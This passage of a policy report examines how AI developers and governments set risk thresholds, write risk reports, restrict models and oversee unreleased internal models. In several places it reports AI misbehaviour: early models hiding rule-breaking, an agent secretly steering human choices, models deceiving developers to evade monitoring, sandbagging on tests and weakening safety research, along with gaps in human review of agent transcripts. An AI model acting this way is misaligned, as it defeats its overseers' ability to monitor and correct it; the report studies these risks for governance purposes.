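All of these moves were upward. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released later in September, are rated High rather than Critical in cybersecurity, but they are separate, weaker models. On the set of recent flaws, Sol succeeded 5.5% of the time and Luna never did. OpenAI has come closer to downgrading whole categories of risk than to downgrading a model. In April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research.

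Developers are probably reluctant to lower a rating because they would have to show that an ability is absent, and a mistake would be embarrassing. But if ratings never come down, each precaution becomes more burdensome, and staff have more reason to resist the next one. A policy could therefore state in advance what evidence would justify a lower tier. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology but notes that laboratory studies may change that conclusion, which leaves some room for a lower rating.

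### Thresholds on precursor abilities

One proposal is to attach obligations to a less dangerous ability that a model would need first. Anthropic did this for AI research by testing whether a model could complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, rather than testing directly whether it could replace a junior researcher. If the model could not complete them, Anthropic considered both research thresholds ruled out. Once a model could, the company would start testing for the full threshold, and it aimed to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so by then.

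If the dangerous ability requires the precursor, a model without the precursor cannot have that ability. But a model with the precursor may still be harmless, so a positive test for the precursor should lead to preparation and closer study before a full restriction.

How much time a precursor gives depends on the rate of progress. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 64-hour tasks, and the precursor is the ability to complete eight-hour tasks. The three doublings between them would take about 14 months at AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months per doubling for security tasks, or six months if progress sped up to one doubling every two months. If the ability jumped between one model and the next, the company might pass both levels at once.

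OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement shows the danger of waiting to see a capability's effects. One of its two signs, a research agent better than any human scientist, would appear early. The other is developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company that waited to confirm this second sign would already have spent months developing models at the speed it was worried about.

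### Quantitative risk tiers

A capability threshold doesn't specify how much harm is acceptable. Some policies try to be more exact by using numerical benchmark scores, which METR notes xAI and Magic rely on heavily, but these scores measure test performance rather than harm. A quantitative risk tier starts with a level of harm and works back to the capability that could cause it.

For example, suppose 200 people a year would attempt a certain attack with a model's help. The model raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and a successful attack would kill 5,000 people. The expected number of extra deaths is then

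200 × 0.00009 × 5,000 = 90 a year.

If safeguards stop 99% of attempts, the figure falls to 0.9. A body with a limit of one expected death a year could then allow release only with those safeguards. It could also calculate how much more capable the next model could be before the same safeguards became inadequate.

This calculation is weak because nobody knows these numbers well. If 2,000 people would try, the expected toll with safeguards is nine a year and the model fails. Still, reviewers can use the calculation to see which estimate they most need to improve, and a company that wants to release the model has to say which numbers it is relying on.

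The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI combines the two approaches. METR quotes its requirement that companies define measurable tiers in terms of capabilities, to which they may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be a level that the model has not reached. OpenAI's framework no longer has an unreached tier for cybersecurity, because Astra has reached Critical, the highest level. A much more capable successor would therefore have the same rating.

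### Abilities that no one listed

The most obvious objection is that a list drawn up in advance can't include an ability that nobody imagined. Companies can also leave off abilities they have imagined. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy named advanced cyber operations, the ability that made Mythos Preview alarming a year later, as a possible danger. It set no threshold for them because the company had not worked out where the line should be or what safeguards it would require.

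Each framework has some provision for unlisted risks. Anthropic promised to keep studying abilities like this one, and its testers had to argue that they had not overlooked a serious threat. Google DeepMind continues to look for other areas of risk. OpenAI keeps a list of Research Categories, which includes deliberate underperformance on tests and the ability to survive and spread without human help. Its framework also covers minor updates that prove unexpectedly capable.

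These provisions mostly lead to more research and set no rules for the model in the meantime. OpenAI's rules for full tracking make this worse because a risk must be measurable to qualify, and a surprising ability usually has no test yet. A stronger catch-all would attach a consequence to the discovery of an unexpected ability. For example, if credible evidence suggested an unlisted ability that could cause severe harm, the model could be limited to its current users under the next tier's safeguards for 30 days while the body wrote a threat model. The company would agree to this response in advance, without having to foresee the specific ability.

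Companies can also drop capabilities from the list. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI wrote in the framework that persuasion does not meet its definition of severe harm and needs solutions from society as a whole. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz agrees that society has to respond but thinks OpenAI should still track the ability, at least for research. Google DeepMind still has a Critical level for harmful manipulation, so a model with this ability could trigger Google DeepMind's policy but not OpenAI's.

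### Lines that blur as a model approaches

Thresholds also become less clear when they have to be applied. Astra had defeated a browser and an operating system, but an outside company had not seen it succeed against a fully hardened target. OpenAI had to judge whether that amounted to "many" hardened systems, and it chose the more cautious reading.

Numerical thresholds still require judgment. One of OpenAI's biology tests had an indicative threshold of 80%, with the most common expert answers as the standard. Astra scored 63%, but 90% when the company counted the model's many refusals as correct answers. OpenAI uses the higher figure because a refusal may conceal knowledge. It also thinks the test may be saturated. For its newer tests of Critical biology, the company admits that setting a threshold is difficult and relies partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

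The best way to handle ambiguous results is to decide in advance who has the burden of proof. If the company must show that a model is below the threshold, an ambiguous result leads to safeguards, as it did with Claude Opus 4. This rule is much harder to accept for a complete halt than for inexpensive safeguards, and a company that expects to halt over every unclear result will be tempted to set higher thresholds.

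Common definitions would help outsiders spot this. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes growing agreement among its members on the main cybersecurity thresholds.

### Companies judging their own models

Setting rules in advance limits a company's discretion only if the company can't easily change them or apply them leniently. In all three policies the company writes the thresholds, and at Anthropic and OpenAI its own leaders make the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This objection is strong because OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" the risk could mean reducing the chance of disaster to one in a million or to one in a hundred.

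Exceptions can also reintroduce commercial pressure. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind also takes other public models into account, because its safeguards achieve less if people can get the same help elsewhere. This is reasonable for one company, but if several do the same, the least careful one may set the standard for the rest.

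Companies also revise their own policies. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect eight days before the company first applied ASL-3. It excludes from its scope the risk from sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who have or can request access to systems that process the model's weights. Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026, according to *The Frontier Safety Framework*. Some revision is unavoidable when the science changes this fast, and the latest Google version added levels. A company could still promise to apply any change that weakens a threshold only to models it has not begun training. This would prevent it from loosening a threshold for a model that was about to cross it.

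Supporters reply that a published rule is better than none even when the company judges itself, because outsiders can compare what the company promised with what it did. Anyone can check that OpenAI's definition of Critical in September 2026 matched the one from April 2025, and the system card includes Irregular's less dramatic findings alongside the company's own. But outsiders can make that comparison only for models and results that the company discloses. If it decided privately that a model was just below a threshold, they might never learn about the decision.

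## The case for continuing risk assessment and graded restrictions

A fixed threshold is most useful when tests can show that a model is clearly below it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher. But in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) warned that ruling out this capability was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

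Some people in the field conclude that an oversight body should keep reassessing a model's risk instead of relying on a single yes-or-no decision. They would have it consider everything that affects the risk, including the model's abilities, tendencies, safeguards and users, and tighten or loosen restrictions by degrees. An unforeseen ability would then need no threshold of its own, because any new evidence could change the assessment. Two weeks after its warning, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy along these lines.

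### Why Anthropic gave up fixed levels

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old version distorted the company's judgement. If Anthropic had found that a model had reached one of the next thresholds, it would have had to protect the model's weights against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that within about two years without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as much. Staff therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think they made unreasonable decisions.

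Karnofsky also describes a "grey zone", in which the evidence is too weak to show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, and nine months and a large randomised trial later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused on such evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm, and that some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity. Anthropic similarly warns in the policy that if careful companies stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

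Karnofsky credits the old policy with one partial success, getting many departments to cooperate on making models harder to trick into helping with weapons. That goal was ambitious but achievable, whereas nobody knew how to reach the next level's goals, and work on them lacked urgency.

The argument about pressure is the most persuasive of these, though it comes from an employee defending a policy he designed. A company that must stop when it finds a danger has a strong reason not to find one. Even without that requirement, however, it would still have commercial reasons to call a model safe.

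### What version 3 requires

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's policy page (2026), updated on 2 December, lists version 3.4, from 8 July, as the latest. The policy still has thresholds, for four dangers:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- sabotage by misaligned models that have access to sensitive systems
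- automating research, especially AI research.

For each threshold, Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It uses AI Safety Levels only to describe its present safeguards. For more capable models, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained the risk, but it does not set a fixed list of measures. Its own plans for automated research include keeping central logs of all critical development work. It lists much stronger protection against theft by states only as a recommendation for the industry.

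Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the threats, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The company must also review its earlier decisions and disclose noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from what it had described.

A report covers every model that is public on a chosen date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models if Anthropic has determined that their risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. Any model that does large-scale research without human help automatically meets this standard.

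Anthropic may also have to analyse a new model between reports. If it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. For a model used only inside the company, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the risks of misalignment or automated research are significantly greater. The Alignment Risk Update for Mythos Preview in April analysed a single model under version 3.

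Neither rule requires the company to restrict the model while it writes the analysis. The 30 days also start when the company makes its own determination, not when staff first use the model. If staff use the model for three weeks before then, the public may learn about the risk more than seven weeks after use began.

### External review and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide how to act on it. They then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group that helps choose the company's directors. If a decision to go ahead depends largely on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

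Version 3.2, from 29 April, let the Trust request an external review and approve the reviewers. The policy does not let the Trust halt a model's training or release.

Anthropic must arrange an external review of a report if the Trust requests one. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see almost the whole report, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

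Outside reviewers can find weaknesses in a company's risk assessment, as a voluntary review of the February report shows. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small, and that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the claim on the evidence in the report alone.

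METR still accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research. Evidence from public reports takes time to accumulate, so it cannot help assess a model that staff started using last week. METR published its review on 8 May, a month after Anthropic announced the much more capable Mythos Preview.

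### The August 2026 Risk Report

In February, Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low". In its next full report, published on 14 August, it raised the rating to "low" and cited the summer's cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the company's main argument still pointed to a very low risk, but that it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

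The report also revealed an unreleased model, which Anthropic calls Model 2. Staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, but it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's combined capability index. Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of automated research, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The public might never have heard of this model under a policy that required assessments only before release.

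Anthropic did not broadly slow development in response to the new rating. The policy attaches no specific restriction to a move from "very low" to "low", so readers learned that the company was more worried but could not tell what it would do if the rating rose again.

A regular assessment also depends on what the company knows about its own safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in those safeguards that lasted from May 2025 until April 2026, and the February report fell within that period. The disclosure supports the use of Risk Reports, but eleven months is a long time for such a gap to stay open.

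Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of Risk Reports but now values them because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose. The company listed eight ways in which a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, such as secretly weakening safety research, and argued that each was unlikely. Mowshowitz objects that dangers someone has planned for are a poor guide to the ones nobody expected. The same objection applies to a fixed list of thresholds, so replacing thresholds with reports does not solve the problem of unforeseen abilities. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, and lists this as a limitation of its analysis.

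### Restrictions by degrees

Oversight bodies can adjust restrictions by degrees as their assessment of a model's risk changes. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) draws on incident response in fields such as cybersecurity to propose measures for models that turn out to be dangerous after release.

| Restriction | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| On users | Remove suspicious users, or admit only approved ones | Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners |
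| On frequency | Limit how often or how long people can use the model | A company allows each account ten requests a day |
| On features | Remove tools or abilities, or filter the answers | OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools |
| On uses | Forbid or block particular purposes | Project Glasswing's partners could do only security work |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model from everyone | A company takes a model offline while it investigates |

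Some graded restrictions work poorly alone. If a dangerous task succeeds on 1% of attempts, a user limited to ten attempts a day still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once within ten days, and someone with ten accounts has the same chance in one day. A limit on frequency therefore allows time to notice the attempts and remove the user.

Having a milder option also changes when a body should act. Suppose again that a missed danger would be 20 times as bad as an unneeded halt. If a halt is the only option, the body should order one when the probability of danger exceeds about 5%. Now suppose it can also cut off the model's internet access, which costs a tenth as much as a halt and would prevent 60% of the harm. If *C* is the cost of a halt and *L* = 20*C* is the loss from a missed danger, cutting off access is worthwhile when

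*p* > 0.1*C*/(0.1*C* + 0.6*L*),

which is about 0.8%. A halt becomes the better choice only above about 10%.

The body can therefore act on much weaker evidence, but it will order fewer halts. At a probability of 7%, it would have stopped the model under the yes-or-no rule, but under graded restrictions it only disconnects the model. If the body has overestimated how much harm disconnection prevents, it may leave a dangerous model running.

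O'Brien and colleagues recommend that companies keep control of access to their models, maintain a team that plans for restricting that access, and tell customers that restrictions may come.

### An order of response for a model in research

*Deployment Corrections* concerns models that customers already use. Restricting a model still in research affects fewer outsiders, but the developer's own staff may depend on it, as Anthropic's do on Model 2. The table adapts the paper's measures to a model that seems to have a dangerous new ability. Published sources support some of the steps, but the full sequence is this report's synthesis.

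| Step | What the company does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hold wider access | Postpones release, new partners and wider staff use | Published practice, as in the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview |
| 2. Preserve records | Saves the checkpoint, prompts, scaffold and logs | Synthesis |
| 3. Confirm | Has a second team repeat the result on new tasks and on the previous model | Synthesis of testing practices |
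| 4. Restrict | Applies the mildest restriction that deals with the danger | Measures from O'Brien and colleagues; choosing the mildest is synthesis |
| 5. Notify | Tells the board, any outsiders at risk and the authorities | Partly from version 3, which requires notice to the board and the Trust; the rest is synthesis |
| 6. Reassess | Reviews the overall risk and its own earlier decisions | Version 3 |
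| 7. Restore | Lifts restrictions one at a time and watches the results | Synthesis |

The first step is to pause any expansion of access, because this is usually easy and keeps every other option open. The next is to save the model checkpoint and logs, because further training may replace the checkpoint and routine deletion may remove the logs. Some restrictions should take effect before the capability is confirmed if the possible harm is immediate or irreversible.

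Suppose testers find signs that an unreleased model can take over a type of industrial controller. The company postpones a preview planned for that week and saves the checkpoint and logs. While a second team repeats the test, staff can still use the model for programming, but without access to outside networks.

By Friday, the second team has confirmed the ability, but only in sessions longer than six hours. The company limits most staff to shorter sessions, but ten specialists keep full access so they can help fix the flaws. It tells the board, the manufacturer and a government institute. A month later, the manufacturer has repaired the controllers and the company has tested a better monitor. The company allows long sessions in one department, and extends them to others only after the monitor has worked in the first.

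The last step in this sequence is the weakest. Staff who want the model back will press for a quick return, while the people who worried about it may have moved on to other work. The company could reduce this risk by keeping each restriction in force until a named reviewer approves its removal, rather than letting it expire at a deadline.

### Judgements that outsiders cannot easily check

Critics dispute whether the February 2026 Risk Report should have covered Mythos Preview. Anthropic began using the model internally on 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect. Version 3.0 required a report to cover an internal model once the company determined that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic can argue that it had no duty to include Mythos Preview until it made that determination, but critics can reply that the company had already seen enough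 during training to arrange a special review.

The company published its analysis of Mythos Preview in April, more than 30 days after internal use began. Outsiders cannot tell whether it missed its deadline unless they know when it made the determination. Version 3.4 makes a similar dispute less likely, but it does so in the company's favour, by allowing a report to leave out a model that staff first used in the month before publication. The separate 30-day rule still applies to such a model.

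The automated-research threshold also leaves a lot to judgement. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of progress. If computation and methods each normally improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold combined gain, doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in a year. In July, Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress stayed steady, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company reasons that such a trend may continue without accelerating. This is a reasonable way to look for runaway progress, but it also exempts more models from compulsory external review, which applies only to models past this threshold unless the Trust requests a review.

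To assess the whole risk, someone must also decide what it includes. Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new policy no longer mentions cyber operations, and suggest that Anthropic may have come to think them unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The cyber ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview therefore still has no threshold, and Mowshowitz finds it odd that the August report doesn't include it among the main threats.

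### The pause commitment

Anthropic's old policy was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. Many people took this as a promise to pause, and some critics say people chose jobs based on it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression, but never thought companies should commit to pausing unilaterally. The policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones.

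Anthropic has kept part of the commitment. It will delay development and release as needed if it has, or will very soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. Version 3.1 adds that the company remains free to pause in other circumstances.

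Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a Risk Report admitting such a risk would alarm people much less than a pause. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and Williams and Freund think it could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals or board approval for the most capable models.

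Williams and Freund came to see the change more positively as they compared the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise and honoured it, it might have fallen behind less careful companies. If it had kept the promise and used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to understate how much its models added to the risk. Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of what the company will do and more information about internal models. They think the change's benefit depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

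Karnofsky concedes that the policy does not force a company to write a good Risk Report. He expects outsiders to compare companies' reports and press for better ones. That pressure is weaker than a duty to stop, and it works only if other companies publish comparable reports.

In November 2026, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is good evidence that a company can restrain itself under a flexible policy, but the pause was narrower than the old commitment, which covered training as well as release. Outsiders can easily see whether Anthropic has released a new model, but they depend on the company to tell them whether its staff are already using a stronger one.

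## The case for outside authority over research deployment

Under company policies, the developer decides whether a model's unexpected ability is dangerous, who hears about it and whether work continues, often while nobody else knows the ability exists. Some researchers, lawmakers and AI executives want someone outside the company to share in those decisions before the model reaches the public. Their proposals range from a duty to tell the government about unreleased models to a power to stop a training run.

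The basic argument is that the company decides whether to halt, but most of the harm from a missed danger would fall on the public. Suppose an unneeded halt would cause losses of 100 (in any unit) for the company and 20 for the public, because useful products arrive late. A missed danger would cause losses of 200 for the company and 2,000 for the public. A company that counts only its own losses will halt when the probability of danger exceeds 100/(100 + 200), or 33%. If it counted everyone's losses, it would halt above 120/(120 + 2,200), or about 5%. An outside body could also halt too readily if it ignored the company's losses, because its threshold would then be about 1%.

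### Models that stay inside the company

Much of the case comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most capable models to be used first inside the companies that build them, and some never to be released. A company can use such a model to automate the work of its own researchers, who are its scarcest staff, and so build the next model sooner. It may then prefer to keep the model from competitors. Rules that take effect only on release would not apply to a model the company keeps to itself.

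Internal models may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than public ones. Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers. One is that a model with hidden goals might do safety research or help train its successor. The other is that a company whose research suddenly accelerated could gain enormous power before anyone outside noticed. Both dangers were hypothetical when Apollo described them in April 2025, and the researchers acknowledged that little was publicly known about how companies used their models internally.

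They also examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" could cover internal use in most of them. But five months later, California passed a law that defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party and regulates internal use through separate provisions.

Stix and colleagues looked to other dangerous fields, especially biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, for a model of how to regulate research itself. Rules in those fields can require risk evaluations and limit who has access inside an organisation. In the United States, for example, a laboratory must register with the government before it possesses certain pathogens, even if it never sells anything. The comparison is weaker for emergent capabilities, because a laboratory usually knows which pathogen it is ordering, while a developer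 may learn what a model can do only after training it.

### The team and the board that Apollo proposed

Stix and colleagues recommend two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. They would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's policies, using technical monitoring and human review. The company would test a model for hidden goals before staff could use it, and set each person's level of access according to need. It would also write a system card before internal use instead of waiting for release, and share it with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. It would plan for emergencies with the government.

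Under this scheme, a company's engineers could not connect a newly trained model to their coding tools until the company had run the tests, decided who needed access and sent the system card to an agency. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, ten months after Apollo's report, was a small step in this direction, though Anthropic designed the review and made the decision itself.

Apollo's report addresses its recommendations to companies, so both of its bodies would belong to the company. They would have the information that outsiders lack, but their members would presumably depend on the company for their jobs. The outside element is that information would be shared with government. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer energy and stronger security in return, which might attract a company, but it could still refuse.

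### What officials would need to see

By late 2026, companies had published more about their internal use of AI, and the figures made Apollo more worried. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies are passing AI research to AI agents, and divides that research into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request while people supervise and approve the results.

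Human review covers very little of this activity. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, or one to two in every thousand. People read about 50 of those, or one in every one to two million of all transcripts. People still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model, but Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to start delegating some of these soon.

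Officials have little reliable information about any of this. Companies disclose what they choose, when they choose, and each uses its own measures. System cards describe individual models at release and say little about how a company organises its research. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) to write a minimum standard of disclosure, with independent checks on what companies report. Their suggested measures include:

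- The share of deliberately planted flaws, such as a secret back door in some code, that gets past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security already does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays.
- The time between an agent's action and a human fix. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.
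- The computing power that agents can spend on experiments without asking anyone.
- The decisions that only people may make, and any case in which an agent made one anyway.
- The share of planted bad proposals that people reject. In one trial, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting 86% of the time.

A sudden rise in the second measure could warn a government that a company was losing control of an incident. If 5,000 alerts arrived at once and people kept reviewing 50 a week, they would need almost two years to finish. The company would presumably add reviewers in an emergency, but nobody outside the company knows how quickly it could.

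These measures show how well a company supervises its agents, so they would reveal a new ability only indirectly. Apollo Research is building a security tool for monitoring AI agents and would probably benefit from stricter monitoring rules. But most of its figures come from the companies themselves.

### What the law requires before release

Several laws now partly cover unreleased models, but none requires a company to tell the authorities promptly just because it has discovered a dangerous ability in a model that only its staff use.

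| Law | In force | Deadline for incident reports | Does a new ability trigger a duty without an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No prompt report, but the ability may appear in the next summary of internal risks |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The same as in California |
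| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No prompt report, but auditors may later check how the company responded |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | Rarely before release; afterwards, companies that signed the Code may have to update their risk report |

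*California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

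The 15-day deadline applies to a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

1. theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
4. a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

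The first three require actual harm, and the fourth is about behaviour. Nobody had been hurt when Anthropic discovered that Mythos Preview could write exploits, so the discovery was not an incident under this definition. The early versions' attempts to hide rule-breaking came closer to being one, but the developer is the first to judge whether such behaviour raises the risk enough to count.

This fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. According to its opening findings, incident reports will help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. The quarterly summaries fill some of the gap, but they can be slow. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after internal use began, so a quarterly summary could easily have arrived after the announcement.

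The definition of catastrophic risk leaves another gap. It covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal closely directed the model might fall outside the definition, however capable the model was.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four kinds of incident but is stricter in some respects. The 72 hours begin when a company determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't gain time by delaying its formal decision. A company also needs the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when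 a large developer fails to follow its own framework. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It goes further than the other two laws by requiring an annual independent audit of each large developer's compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A developer's framework must also cover the risks of internal use (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). An auditor could therefore check whether the company followed its own rules after discovering a new ability, though perhaps a year later. As in the other states, the 72-hour deadline applies only to critical safety incidents. The maximum penalties are the same as New York's (Carahsoft, *IL AI Safety Measures Act*).

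The European Union's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Its recitals, which guide interpretation, also exclude a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model used only for research inside the company that developed it could fit that description.

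The Act still applies in part before a model is released. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the conditions for "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model meets them if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission may therefore learn that a large model is coming, but the threshold does not measure what the model can do.

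The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. This is the part of the Act best suited to emergent capabilities, because a model trained with little computation may still turn out to be dangerous. The panel can also send an alert about a specific risk from a model already designated. But it can warn only about risks it knows about, and it has no routine access to models that companies have not released.

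Companies that signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice have made more detailed promises. They agreed to define risk tiers in advance, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, and update the report if something materially undermines their reasons for calling the risk acceptable. A newly discovered ability could require an update even if no incident has occurred. For a model on the market, this is the closest these rules come to a duty triggered by the discovery itself. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

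A legislature could close the gap by adding a fifth kind of incident to the California list: credible evidence that an unreleased model has reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds. The developer would report it confidentially within, say, 72 hours, without waiting to confirm the ability. The main objection is that a company could avoid the duty by not testing for such abilities, or by setting its thresholds high. The rule would therefore work best alongside audits like those in Illinois and compulsory testing before internal use.

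### The response to Mythos Preview in Washington

The US government responded to Mythos Preview mainly by cooperating with AI developers. It reached testing agreements with them in May 2026, and an executive order in June provided for voluntary early access to new models. Officials can learn a great deal this way, but companies still largely decide which models to share and when.

OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal framework would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate leading models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that CAISI could not block a release, and that a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. A check before release would also come too late for a danger that arises during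 internal use.

Members of Congress proposed stronger powers in two bills from July 2026. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency authority over dangerous AI, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give such authority to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Pistillo and colleagues, who cite both bills, doubt that officials could use these powers well without knowing how companies run their research. An order to contain a model may fail if AI agents already control much of the process that officials are trying to stop.

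China's national emergency response plan, revised in 2025, lists AI safety alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. Such a plan can speed up the response once officials recognise a danger, but if an ability has appeared only inside a company, someone still has to tell them about it.

### Proposals to pace development

Other proposals would control how fast capabilities grow, so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,300 people have now signed. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not call for an immediate pause.

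The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a certain level of capability is developed, within a country or internationally. The group previously imagined that international coordination would come before serious domestic rules, but now thinks it may be good to start with domestic rules. A country can regulate its own companies without waiting for a treaty, though it then has to worry about companies elsewhere.

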